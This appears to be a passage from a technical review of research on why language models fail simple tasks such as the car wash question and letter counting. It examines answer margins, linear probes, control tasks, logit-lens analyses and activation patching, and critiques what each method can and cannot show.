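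Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about prompting in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests that include numbers inviting a calculation but cannot work as stated, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the problem and declined to go along with the request in 54.8% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 45.5%, and the weakest of the 12 models in 8.8%. These figures don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers rewrote and selected the requests to cause failures. Asking a model to check first whether the task was feasible substantially improved the scores of the two models they tested it on.

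Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge but the framing of the task suppresses it. Their main evidence comes from requests where a model noticed the problem but complied anyway. When asked about the underlying fact without the rest of the task, each of the four models tested answered correctly in more than 90% of these cases. But a model that has already noticed the problem can be expected to know the fact. The researchers did not repeat this test on the harder cases, where a model never mentions the problem, which made up 31% of Claude Opus 4.7's responses. They also had no matching feasible requests, so a prompt that made models suspicious of everything would have looked like a success.

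### Do newer models still fail?

The original question is no longer a good test for new models, because some answer it correctly but may have memorised the answer. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, says it won't work any more because models have learned it from online discussions. She seems only partly right, since 36 of the 49 votes in a later poll of 50 models, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, were for walking. Paired questions also help detect memorisation, because a model that had memorised "drive" would probably also say it about the gift card.

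Chris Hay, also of IBM, says that the models that fail are typically small or have "thinking" switched off, so they answer without first writing out their reasoning. Wunderlich's results partly support him, since Grok-4.1 was right in eight of ten runs with reasoning and in none without it. Size explains less, because the small Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right every time and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro only four times. Li and colleagues used each provider's default settings and did not vary the amount of reasoning, so how much reasoning improves selectivity is unknown.

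On the presence scenarios, the best models of July 2026 rarely or never missed the constraint, while GPT-5.4 missed it more than half the time. But in at least 12% of answers across the benchmark, even the best models applied constraints that were absent. The strongest models' remaining errors are therefore mostly the reverse of the error that made the question famous.

### Changing the distance

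If a model's weights are public, researchers can measure how strongly it favours each answer, not just which one it gives. Li and colleagues did this for seven open models with a version of the answer margin:

s = log P("walk") − log P("drive")

A positive s means the model favours walking. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six wordings of the question. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving in all six.

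The researchers then moved the car wash through 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they did the same with a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if it is close and driving if it is far away. If the need for the car governed the decision, the distance to the car wash would not matter. The model would favour driving at every distance d, and a graph of s would be flat:

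s_wash(d) < 0 for every d

If the constraint is only one influence among several, the two graphs should have the same shape, with the car wash lower by a roughly constant amount δ:

s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ, where δ is negative

The results looked like the second formula. Both graphs fell as the distance grew, and their correlation was at least 0.80 for every model. The same was true when the researchers replaced the car wash with a petrol station or a tyre shop. For the car wash, the average shift ranged from −2.0 to −10.1 across models. The six models that failed at 100 metres switched to "drive" only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Li and colleagues conclude that the constraint shifts the decision without controlling it.

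GPT-OSS-120B follows the same pattern. Its average shift is −2.5, only slightly larger than the −2.0 of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. The models differ mainly in how much they favour walking to begin with. For coffee 10 metres away, s is +4.6 for the smaller model and +0.9 for the larger one. A shift of −2.5 takes the larger model from +0.9 to −1.6, which favours driving. If it had started at +4.6, the same shift would have left it at +2.1, and it would have recommended walking.

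GPT-OSS-120B's success is also fragile. In Wunderlich's test, where the car wash was 50 metres away and the model had to give a reason, it gave the correct answer, "drive", in only one run out of ten. In CORE-100, it chose the right action for presence constraints less than half the time.

The graphs are weaker evidence for a constant shift than the correlations suggest, because any two graphs that fall steadily with distance will be correlated. For Qwen3-8B, the average shift is −4.9, but the gap between the graphs is 8.8 at 10 metres. Even a model that always respected the constraint might not produce a perfectly flat graph, because it might be more confident in "drive" at 20 kilometres, where distance is another reason to take the car. Six models switch from one answer to the other as the distance changes, even though the need for the car stays the same, and this is stronger evidence.

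A large enough shift can also produce the right answer every time. Li and colleagues varied the price of a cheaper shop that could not provide the service someone needed. The graphs with and without the constraint were again correlated, but five of the six models tested chose the suitable shop at every price. It would be hard to distinguish such a model, from its answers alone, from one in which the constraint fully controls the decision.

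### What the answers leave open

Li and colleagues describe their claims as behavioural. When they say a model is right for the wrong reason, they mean that it answers one question correctly but gets the paired question wrong. They make no claim about the computation that produced the correct answer.

The shift in the graphs could arise inside a model in at least two ways. The model might represent the fact that the car has to be at the car wash but give it too little weight, like the invented network with w set to 0.5. Or the word "car" might make "drive" more likely because the two words often occur together in training text. The coffee shop question does not mention a car, so comparing it with the car wash question cannot rule out this second explanation. In another test, the researchers hid or replaced only the stated purpose of the trip in the car wash question. The effect was usually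 smaller than that of changing the distance and was not always in the same direction, which suggests that the shift may not come from the constraint alone.

Minimal pairs make word association a less likely explanation, since nearly all the words stay the same, but they don't exclude it. "Couch" probably occurs near words about vehicles more often than "lamp" does. One model could in principle get all 100 pairs right through many separate associations like this, and another through a general ability to work out what an errand requires. New pairs built around unusual objects might reveal which model relies on associations, but if both kept answering correctly, only measurements of their hidden states could distinguish them.

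## Can the right answer be read from inside a model that answers wrongly?

The most common way to look for an answer inside a model is to train a linear probe. A researcher collects questions with known answers, runs the model on each one, and saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and token position. The probe learns to predict the right answer from these saved numbers, while the model itself stays unchanged. For a yes/no property, the formula is

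P(yes) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The function σ turns the weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until the probe gives high probabilities to the "yes" examples and low ones to the "no" examples.

A hidden state often has thousands of numbers, and a probe with 5,000 weights can fit nearly any labelling of 5,000 examples, even a random one. Researchers therefore test a probe on examples left out of its training. Those examples can still be too similar to the training examples. The logical conclusions that Villuri and colleagues used come from 30 structures, each written out in 20 topics. If the same structure appeared in both training and testing, a probe could succeed by learning what that structure's valid conclusion usually looks like. So they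 trained on 29 structures, tested on the thirtieth, and repeated this until they had left out every structure once. They also chose the layer using only the training structures, since picking the layer with the best test score would have overstated the probe's accuracy.

### Control tasks

A probe can pass such a test and still reveal little about the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied probes that give each word in a sentence one of 45 labels, such as noun or verb. Its linear probe computes one weighted sum for each label and uses a softmax to turn the sums into probabilities. Many words take the same label almost everywhere, so a probe that can identify each word could memorise its usual label, even if the language model had learned nothing about grammar.

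To measure this, Hewitt and Liang built a control task. Each word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 labels at random and keeps it in every sentence. Grammar is no help here, so a probe has to memorise the labels word by word. They then compare the two scores:

probe selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, which is different from a model's selectivity on minimal pairs. On hidden states from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one extra nonlinear layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because it did almost as well on meaningless labels. Selectivity can also change which layer looks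 best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

However, success on a control task doesn't always come from the probe itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested its own probing method, which scored 74.48% on a control task, about 20 points below its score on the real one. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this would have made it the least selective method in the study, although other tests there suggested the opposite. The measure assumes that hidden states carry no information about the random labels. But each random label depends only on the word, so if the hidden states identify words clearly, even a very simple probe can learn the labels.

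Control tasks are most useful when they target a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning lead to the right answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning do so more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting each state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes score 0.26 to 0.28 higher than this control on average, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

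### The claim that models know more than they show

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2025) reports that models sometimes encode the correct answer while writing a wrong one. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on hidden states at the tokens where a model states its answer. They also used a probe to pick the best of 30 answers a model had written to the same question.

Telling true answers from false ones is weaker evidence of knowledge than it sounds. The hidden states might reflect only how uncertain the model is about an answer, and recognising that one answer is wrong does not require having the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore define knowledge of a fact by how well a score ranks many possible answers to one question:

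K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score has a clearly higher K than every external score.

Gekhman and colleagues tested this on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from an open model and used another language model to judge which were correct. If the model never produced the dataset's correct answer, they added it to the sampled answers. They tried three external scores: the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Their internal score came from a linear probe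 trained on separate questions, mostly ones the model could already answer.

One question was which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, was much more likely to write "BMW" than the other answers. The list had two correct answers and four incorrect ones, giving eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer ranked higher in three pairs by the probability of writing it, in five by the probability of "True", and in all eight by the probe's score. In 1,000 attempts, the model never wrote "Volvo Buses", the dataset's answer.

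Across the three models, the probe's K averaged 40% higher than that of the best external score. This difference is relative, so if the best external score ranked half the pairs correctly, a probe with a 40% higher K would rank 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama-3-8B. For 7.2% of questions, the model never wrote a correct answer and gave the dataset's answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one.

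The size of the gap also depends heavily on the external score. The probability of "True" beat the other two in every comparison, and it is the main reason Llama's gap is small. So some of what looks hidden when a model writes an answer becomes visible when the model is asked to check one. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but the study tried only three, so a better way of questioning the models could narrow the gap further.

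### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues argue that much of the knowledge researchers call hidden is already in the logits. Their clearest case is Qwen3-0.6B, the small model that answered YES to all 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion follows from a list of premises. Each invalid conclusion differed from a valid one by a single change, most often an added or removed negation. The model had to reply with one word, so a probe could not get the verdict from how an answer was written.

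They score the probe and the answer margin by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC resembles K, except that K compares answers to the same question.

Suppose three valid conclusions have margins of 5, 4 and 3 in favour of YES, and three invalid ones have margins of 3.5, 2 and 1. Every margin is above 0, so the model answers YES six times and is right half the time. If we pair each valid conclusion with each invalid one, the valid one has the higher margin in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. If the model answered YES only when the margin exceeded 2.5, it would get five of the six right. Adding the same amount to every margin can change the answers without changing the AUC.

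The real measurements for Qwen3-0.6B were similar:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| The model's answers | 50% correct |
| Answer margin | AUC 0.887 |
| Linear probe at layer 18 | AUC 0.964 |
| Answers after moving the threshold | 81.0% correct |
| Verdicts from the probe | 89.8% correct |

The margin achieves more than four fifths of the probe's improvement over guessing. It depends only on the relative probabilities of the two answers, so a researcher can compute it without access to hidden states.

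To move the threshold, Villuri and colleagues fitted a single number on 29 structures and tested it on the thirtieth. The number was about 2.93 every time. The median of all the margins worked equally well as a threshold and required no labelled answers, but it required knowing that half the conclusions were valid.

Other evidence suggests that the threshold causes many of the errors. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy to about 82%. The margin's AUC hardly changed, from 0.880 to 0.893, but the average margin moved from 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold to almost exactly on it. The examples seem to have corrected the balance between YES and NO more than they improved the model's logic. Across 90 combinations of model and prompt wording, accuracy fell as the margins moved away from the threshold (a rank correlation of −0.93). Letting the small model write out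 its reasoning raised accuracy more, to 90.2%, which suggests that the extra text added computation.

The probe's score of 0.964 makes it look as if the model had done more logic than it had. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises and trained a new probe, it still scored 0.817, so many invalid conclusions could be recognised without checking them against the premises. The probe without premises scored 0.933 on negated conclusions but 0.592 on conclusions in which two things had swapped roles, compared with 0.915 when the model saw the premises. The swapped-role conclusions are the best evidence that the hidden states reflect a comparison between premises and conclusion.

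The probe's advantage over the margin was smaller in larger models. Its AUC was higher by 0.076 at 0.6 billion parameters, but only by 0.010 at 4 billion and 0.008 at 8 billion. The probe was still useful in some cases, giving the right verdict on 63.4% of the 82 questions that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or undetected

The comparison that Villuri and colleagues propose for chance-level answers distinguishes three regimes, which the invented travel network can illustrate. For nearby destinations, its margin in favour of "walk" is

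m = 2 − (1 + w × c) = 1 − w × c

where c is 1 if the car has to come along. With w at 0.5, the margin is 0.5 when the car has to come and 1 when it does not. The network always answers "walk", but the margin separates the two cases perfectly, and a threshold of 0.75 would correct every answer. With w at 0, the margin is always 1. No threshold can help, although a probe can still read c from the hidden state.

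| Regime | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | Invented network | What could correct the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | high | high | w = 0.5 | a new threshold |
| Concealed | near 0.5 | high | w = 0 | access to the hidden states |
| Undetected | near 0.5 | near 0.5 | c missing from the state | nothing that these measurements reveal |

Qwen3-0.6B is mostly miscalibrated on the logic questions, with a small concealed part. Some models fit none of the three descriptions. When a prompt asked for the arbitrary letters B and A instead of YES and NO, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, meaning that it ranked invalid conclusions above valid ones almost every time. The model had apparently computed the right verdict but attached it to the wrong letter, an error that moving a threshold cannot correct.

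In the task about an ant on a grid, each false position is the true endpoint of a different ant's path, so that the position alone would not reveal whether a conclusion was false. A probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so almost nothing was detectable. On paths of two or three moves, the margin's AUC was 0.587 and the probe's was 0.704. The probe could therefore detect a verdict about the ant when the task was easier, which makes its near-failure on the longer paths more informative.

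Villuri and colleagues predict that nothing will correct the answers in the undetected regime. Their measurements don't support a claim that broad, because a model that cannot track the ant before giving a one-word answer might still succeed by writing down each position.

### When the wording gives the answer away

Studies of hidden knowledge often train probes on answers that a model has written freely. Such a probe may succeed because correct and incorrect answers differ in surface features of the text. Villuri and colleagues tested this by having models write conclusions instead of judging them, then comparing probes with a classifier that used only ten features of the written text, such as its length and whether it was complete.

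When two strong language models judged which answers were correct, the ten features reached an AUC of 0.947 for the 4-billion-parameter model, while the probe reached 0.818. Combining the two added nothing. The features did well because these models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot without looking inside the model.

The way researchers mark answers can create a similar illusion. When Villuri and colleagues marked an answer as correct if it contained the right keywords, the probe appeared to do well, with an AUC of 0.856, but the surface features reached 0.870. More careful marking cut the share of answers counted as correct from 15.7% to 5.5%. Four measures of the question's difficulty, including the number of premises, predicted correctness better than any probe of the hidden state before the model had written anything.

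This is a good reason to include a text-only comparison, but it doesn't refute the earlier studies. Villuri and colleagues' models were writing logical conclusions, and short factual answers such as "Volvo Buses" offer fewer clues of this kind. A misplaced threshold can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found either, because K depends only on the ranking of answers within a question. But their main comparisons were between the probe and scores from the model's own probabilities. Comparing the probe with a classifier that read only the text of the question and answer would show whether the probe needed the hidden states.

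### Sorting individual errors

Average accuracy doesn't show which individual questions a model had the right answer to internally. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless draw that conclusion from averages in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, which tests planning problems such as working out what an action changes or whether a goal can ever be reached. They trained a linear probe to predict whether a proposed answer was valid, and compared it with the model's own judgement of the same answer. Averaged over the Qwen3.5 models, the probe was right 66% of the time and the model 50%.

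Huang and colleagues report that the probe was right and the model wrong in 32.0% of cases, which they call externalization failures. Both were wrong in 18.0%, which they call "latent absent". The other two figures below can be calculated from the averages.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 34% | 32% |
| Probe wrong | 16% | 18% |

The table does not fully support these labels. If the probe's success were independent of the model's, we would expect the probe to be right and the model wrong in 0.66 × 0.50, or 33%, of cases, which is close to the observed 32%. Even a probe that guessed at random would be right on half of the model's errors, or 25% of all cases. The share of externalization failures therefore does not measure how often the model had the answer but failed to express it. Huang and colleagues also compare the probe with the model's judgements rather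 than its margins, so a misplaced threshold may account for part of the gap.

The differences between tasks are more informative. The probe was right 88% of the time when the task was to work out what an action changes, but only about 58% of the time on two tasks that require reasoning about everything that could eventually happen. Huang and colleagues suggest that models may largely lack the ability that these harder tasks require.

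They also checked whether their labels predicted which errors could be fixed with help. They gave the largest Qwen3.5 model a complete list of the facts or actions reachable in each problem, expecting this to correct mainly the "latent absent" cases. It corrected 14.3% of those and 12.2% of the externalization failures, a difference that could easily be chance.

### What a failed probe means

A probe can fail because the information is absent or because the probe is unsuitable. Sion (2026) met this problem in *Before the Choice*, a study of Google's open model Gemma-4-31B. The model read a small map made of arbitrary labels and had to choose between two actions, each leading down a different path. Sion wanted to know whether the hidden state just before the answer contained information about the path the model was about to reject. The model did the task reasonably well, choosing correctly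 on 48 of 60 longer maps.

The first probe predicted the second stop on the rejected path from six labels. A prediction counted as correct only if the probe was right on both maps of a related pair, which independent guesses would achieve about 2.8% of the time. The probe scored 2.0% over 293 pairs, while a baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, but no hidden states, scored 19.5%.

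Sion's probe did not detect rejected paths, but this does not show that the model fails to represent them. The probe also failed on easier targets, including labels printed in the prompt and a label that the prompt explicitly linked to the chosen action. It worked by comparing the hidden state with a fixed vector for each label, taken without any context. Ordinary linear probes on the model's hidden states recovered its choice with 97 to 100% accuracy.

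When Sion instead represented each label by its hidden state in the prompt, the best version of the probe got about 69% of pairs right. This success was no easier to interpret than the failure, because only two labels could be the second stop, one on each path, so identifying the one on the chosen path also identified the other. A control that did this scored 82%.

Sion therefore designed new pairs of maps. The rejected path now had two branches, one leading to a reward and one to a dead end, and the branch with the reward differed between the two maps in a pair. The chosen path and the hidden states that represented the two candidate labels stayed the same. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Sion also required the probe to pass a positive control, a test on information that the model almost certainly has. The probe had to pick the first stop on the chosen path from twelve labels with at least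 80% accuracy.

The probe at first scored only 39.9% on the test, so Sion treated its chance-level result on the rejected path as inconclusive. With more training data and a better layer, the probe passed with 88.6%. It also identified which branch continued the chosen path 75.6% of the time, but on the rejected path it was still right only 52.1% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing (p = 0.18).

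Bayes' rule shows why the positive control matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe fails 95% of the time when the information is absent. If it would also fail 90% of the time when the information is present, a failure multiplies the odds of absence by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If, after a positive control, we believe it would fail only 20% of the time when the information is present, a failure multiplies the odds by 4.75. Sion's first failure was therefore almost no evidence of absence. The last one is some evidence, but it is hard to say how much, because a probe that can read the chosen path may still be bad at reading the rejected one.

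*Refit the Probe* (2026) repeats its analysis with a probe that has an extra nonlinear layer, to check whether its linear probes missed information stored in a nonlinear form. In one network where the linear probe scored only 0.560, the nonlinear probe scored 0.525, so the linear probe's simplicity is unlikely to explain its low score.

A probe's result can also depend on the position of the hidden state it reads and the order of the text. In Sion's final experiment, the rules that differed between the two maps came after the candidate labels in the prompt, so the labels' hidden states could not reflect them. When those rules came first, the probe identified the continuation of the rejected path 70.3% of the time. This result was exploratory and used a different set of maps, but it means that the failure at 52.1% does not show that the model never represents the path it rejects.

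## Why do models miscount letters and repeated words?

Researchers have probably traced miscounting further through a network than any other failure on a simple task. The right answer is a small number that usually fits in one token, so they can measure how strongly the network predicts it at every layer.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied 12 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. The models had to give the next token after prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". Across 10,000 questions, the right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33%. The base models scored close to that, and the versions trained to follow instructions scored around 40%.

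The base Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" to most questions, whatever the word. The Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the three numbers. A model can do either without counting, and either would get about a third of the answers right on a balanced test.

Datta and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict how often a given letter occurs, and tested them on words and tokens that the probes had not seen. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy depended on which hidden state the probe read:

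| Hidden state | What the probe predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A single token | the letter's count in that token | above 90% in early layers |
| Last token of the word | the letter's count in the word | above 80% |
| Last token of the prompt | the letter's count in the word | below 80% |

The model produces its answer at the last token of the prompt, so some of the information seems to be lost before it reaches that token. But even the lowest of these accuracies was well above the accuracy of the model's own answers, and Datta and colleagues conclude that the models encode the count but fail to use it.

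The researchers did not use control tasks, because a probe cannot have memorised the counts of words it never saw. But it could still rely on word length. A word with three e's is usually longer than a word with one, and they sampled their words by count, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting long words. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) reports this problem in its own data. When it sampled words by count, its probes beat simple predictors such as word length in only 2 of 16 models. After it balanced word length, the probes did so in 14 of 16, by at most 0.259 over a baseline of 0.404. Models therefore probably carry some information about letter counts, but an accuracy of 80% may make that information look more precise than it is.

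### Reading the answer at every layer

Applying the logit lens to the last token at every layer shows how each answer's score changes through the network. Researchers first rescale each hidden state the way the network does before its output step.

Suppose the question is how many p's there are in "apple", and only three answers are in play. These numbers are invented:

| | Logit of "1" | Logit of "2" | Logit of "3" | P("1") − P("2") |
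|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.40 |
| Final layer | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | +0.23 |

The correct answer, "2", is ahead of "1" in the middle layer but behind it at the end. The last column shows the measure that Datta and colleagues track, the probability of the model's actual answer minus the probability of the correct one. It rises here because the logit of "1" increases more than the logit of "2", which also increases. A growing gap therefore doesn't show that anything lowered the correct answer's logit.

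Datta and colleagues averaged this gap over about 100 questions that each model got wrong and found that it grew mainly in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP in the second-to-last layer accounted for about 4% of probability, the final layer's attention for 9% and its MLP for 8%. In Llama-3.2-3B, almost all of the effect came from the final MLP, at about 7.5%. The researchers call these components "negative circuits" and conclude that they suppress a correct answer computed earlier. The larger and instruction-tuned models showed a similar pattern.

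### Copying hidden states between prompts

For activation patching, Datta and colleagues use pairs of prompts with different correct answers, such as the clean prompt "The number of a's in apple is" and the corrupted prompt "The number of a's in ada is". They copy one state at a time from the clean run into the corrupted run.

They measure the result with a score for the clean prompt's answer, here "1":

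Δ = logit of the correct answer − average logit of the two strongest wrong answers

The restoration score says how much of the difference between the two runs the copied state brings back:

restoration = (Δ patched − Δ corrupted) / (Δ clean − Δ corrupted)

Suppose Δ is 2 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run. If copying one state raises the corrupted run's Δ to 0.5, the restoration is (0.5 + 1) / (2 + 1) = 0.5, which means the copied state carries half of the effect. If Δ stays at −1, the restoration is 0. If Δ falls to −1.3, the restoration is −0.1, which means the copied state made the correct answer less likely.

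Attention consists of parallel units called heads. Datta and colleagues looked for heads that carry letter information to the end of the prompt and found no specialised ones, only mild effects scattered over many layers. One head in the final layer of Qwen2.5-3B had a negative restoration score of about 10 to 15%, which they take as further evidence of suppression.

### Suppression, or a habit of answering "1"?

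Qwen's tendency to answer "1" could explain much of this evidence without any suppressed count. Suppose a network has no information about the word and, before its final layer, gives "1", "2" and "3" a probability of 1/3 each. The final layer then adds 1 to the logit of "1" on every question, which changes the probabilities to 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. On the questions this network gets wrong, the final layer has lowered the probability of the correct answer from 0.33 to 0.21 and opened a gap of 0.36 between it and "1". This looks like suppression even though the network never had a correct count.

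Looking only at wrong answers creates a similar problem for Llama, which doesn't default to any one answer. A model answers with its most probable token, so the final gap can't be negative when the answer is wrong. In early layers, where digits have almost no probability, the gap is near zero. The gap is therefore bound to grow somewhat in whichever layers determine the answer.

Questions whose correct answer is "1" would help separate the two explanations. Qwen's late layers should make "1" less likely if they suppress the correct count, but more likely if they favour "1" regardless of the correct count. Another test would check whether the logit of "2" relative to that of "1" is higher for words that contain the letter twice. If it is, the model has the same kind of threshold error as the one that answered YES to everything.

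The patching result is harder to explain by a fixed preference. A head that pushed "1" equally hard on every prompt would have a restoration score of 0, because copying its output from one run to another would change nothing. A negative score means the head's output depends on the prompt in some way. But the researchers weighted each score by its size when averaging. If nine scores were 0 and one was −0.15, this method would give −0.15, while an ordinary average would give −0.015. They also kept only pairs in which Δ was positive on the clean prompt. For a model that nearly always prefers "1", most of those prompts presumably have "1" as the correct answer, so the test provides little evidence about miscounts.

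So the data fit a late preference for certain answers at least as well as they fit active suppression of the right one. Both could be true, since a preference for "1" might override a weak but correct count. But to show that, researchers would need to find the correct count in a form the model could have used to produce its answer.

### Ten apples

Letters are an awkward test of counting because the model doesn't receive them separately. Venkatesh (2026) avoids this problem in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* by asking models how many times "apple" appears in a list that repeats the word ten times, with each "apple" a single token. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly.

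Small changes to the list affected whether the models counted correctly. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B got the right answer when commas separated the words, but Llama-3.2-1B did not. Llama-3.2-1B could count ten copies of the digit "1" or "0", but it answered 8 for "apple", "cat" and "the". So it can produce the answer "10", but only for some kinds of list.

Linear probes could recover the count in all five models, including those that failed the task. Venkatesh trained the probes on lists of 3 to 15 repeated words and scored them by R², the share of the variation in the true count that their predictions account for. In Llama-3.2-1B, R² was above 0.99 from the first layer on. In the two Qwen models that succeeded, it fell to about 0.85 by the last layer, so how well a probe can decode the count does not explain which models succeed.

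It's also unclear whether the probes decoded the number of apples or the length of the list. There were only 13 lists of repeated words, and the two numbers were the same in all of them. When Venkatesh replaced one apple with a banana, all five models gave the wrong count, and Qwen2.5-3B still answered 10. Perhaps the probe decoded the length of the list, and Qwen used that length to answer.

Venkatesh traces each wrong answer to a late MLP block. In Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens gives 12 as the leading digit before the block in layer 14, and 8 after it. For Llama-3.2-3B, the block in layer 26 changes 10 to 14. Venkatesh then removed the first of these blocks by setting its output to zero, and did the same in the larger model. For the larger model, Venkatesh also tried replacing the block's output with its average on lists of different words:

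| Apples | Llama 1B, intact | Llama 1B, block removed | Llama 3B, block removed | Llama 3B, block averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

The block affects the answer, but in Llama-3.2-1B it doesn't overwrite a correct one. Removing it never fixes a wrong count, and with eight apples, removing it makes a correct count wrong. Before the block, the leading number is 12 for every length tested from 7 to 15, so the answer is already wrong at every length except 12. With twelve apples, the model outputs 16 without the block.

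The account fits Llama-3.2-3B better. Averaging the block's output gives the right answer for 8, 9 and 11 apples, and moves the answer for 10 apples from 14 to 11. But before the block, the leading number is 10 whether there are 10, 11 or 12 apples, so here too there was no exact count for the block to remove. Venkatesh made these internal measurements on one prompt per condition, so it is hard to know how far they generalise.

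### A count the output cannot read

In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) proposes that the count never reaches the output in a usable form, so nothing has to override it for the model to answer wrongly. Garcia gave models from the Pythia, Qwen3 and Mistral families short passages about animals and asked how many cats each passage mentioned. The passages varied in length and in the number of other animals, so a probe could not recover the count from text length alone. In Qwen3-8B, probes at the last token recovered the count almost perfectly from layer 2 on.

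Garcia compared the output weights for each digit with the direction in which the hidden state moves as the count grows. The cosine between them is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if moving along the count direction leaves the digit's score unchanged. The cosines were at most 0.032, no larger than random directions would give.

Yet Qwen3-8B had almost the same cosine, 0.015, on a more varied set of counting questions, and it answered 88.7% of those correctly. So the misalignment alone can't be enough to cause failure. Later layers can move information from one direction to another before the output is computed, and they presumably do so on the easier questions.

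Garcia also retrained only the output weights for the digits 1 to 9. When the model could choose only among these digits, its accuracy rose from 13.7% to 60.7% for animals and from 49.3% to 98.0% for letters. When it could output any token, its accuracy on the animal questions was 0% because other tokens scored higher. The retrained weights compute nine weighted sums of the final hidden state, so they amount to a linear probe with nine labels. The improvement confirms that the count can be decoded from that state, but it doesn't show that misaligned weights caused the original errors.

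Adjusting the attention weights in every layer worked much better and gave 83.1% in free writing. The adjustment may have helped an existing count reach the output, or taught the model to count in a new way.

### Where the explanations conflict

Most of Qwen3-8B's errors seem to occur because the count never became readable, not because the late layers suppressed it. If late suppression caused most errors, the logit lens should show the correct answer in the lead before the last layers. Garcia measured the correct number leading on 41.6% of prompts at the best layer and on 38.6% at the end, so on average the late layers lower that share by a few percentage points at most.

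Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in other models. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, they asked seven models with 14 to 72 billion parameters to count the items in a bracketed list. In a lens analysis of a sample of failures from Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 2 27B, the correct final digit led in the middle layers, but the wrong one overtook it in the late layers. This is better evidence for late interference than a probe would provide, because the lens uses the model's own output weights.

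The models also failed in different ways on identical lists. With common English words, Qwen2.5-32B was right every time for 10 items, 5% of the time for 11 and 75% of the time for 12. It often gave a nearby even number when the true count was odd. Llama 3.1 70B usually gave too low a number, and OLMo 2 32B favoured a few mid-range numbers. All seven models did better on random strings than on common words, even though the strings took about four times as many tokens, so splitting the items into more tokens did not explain the errors.

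Probes recovered the true count in 85 to 96% of the cases each model got wrong, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. This figure is more informative than the share of all cases where the probe was right and the model wrong. As in Huang and colleagues' planning study, that share was about what we would expect if the probe's errors were independent of the model's. As with the apples, the probe may have relied on the length of the list. A probe trained on lists of up to 10 items also predicted about 10 for every longer list, so whatever it relied on was not a general scale for number.

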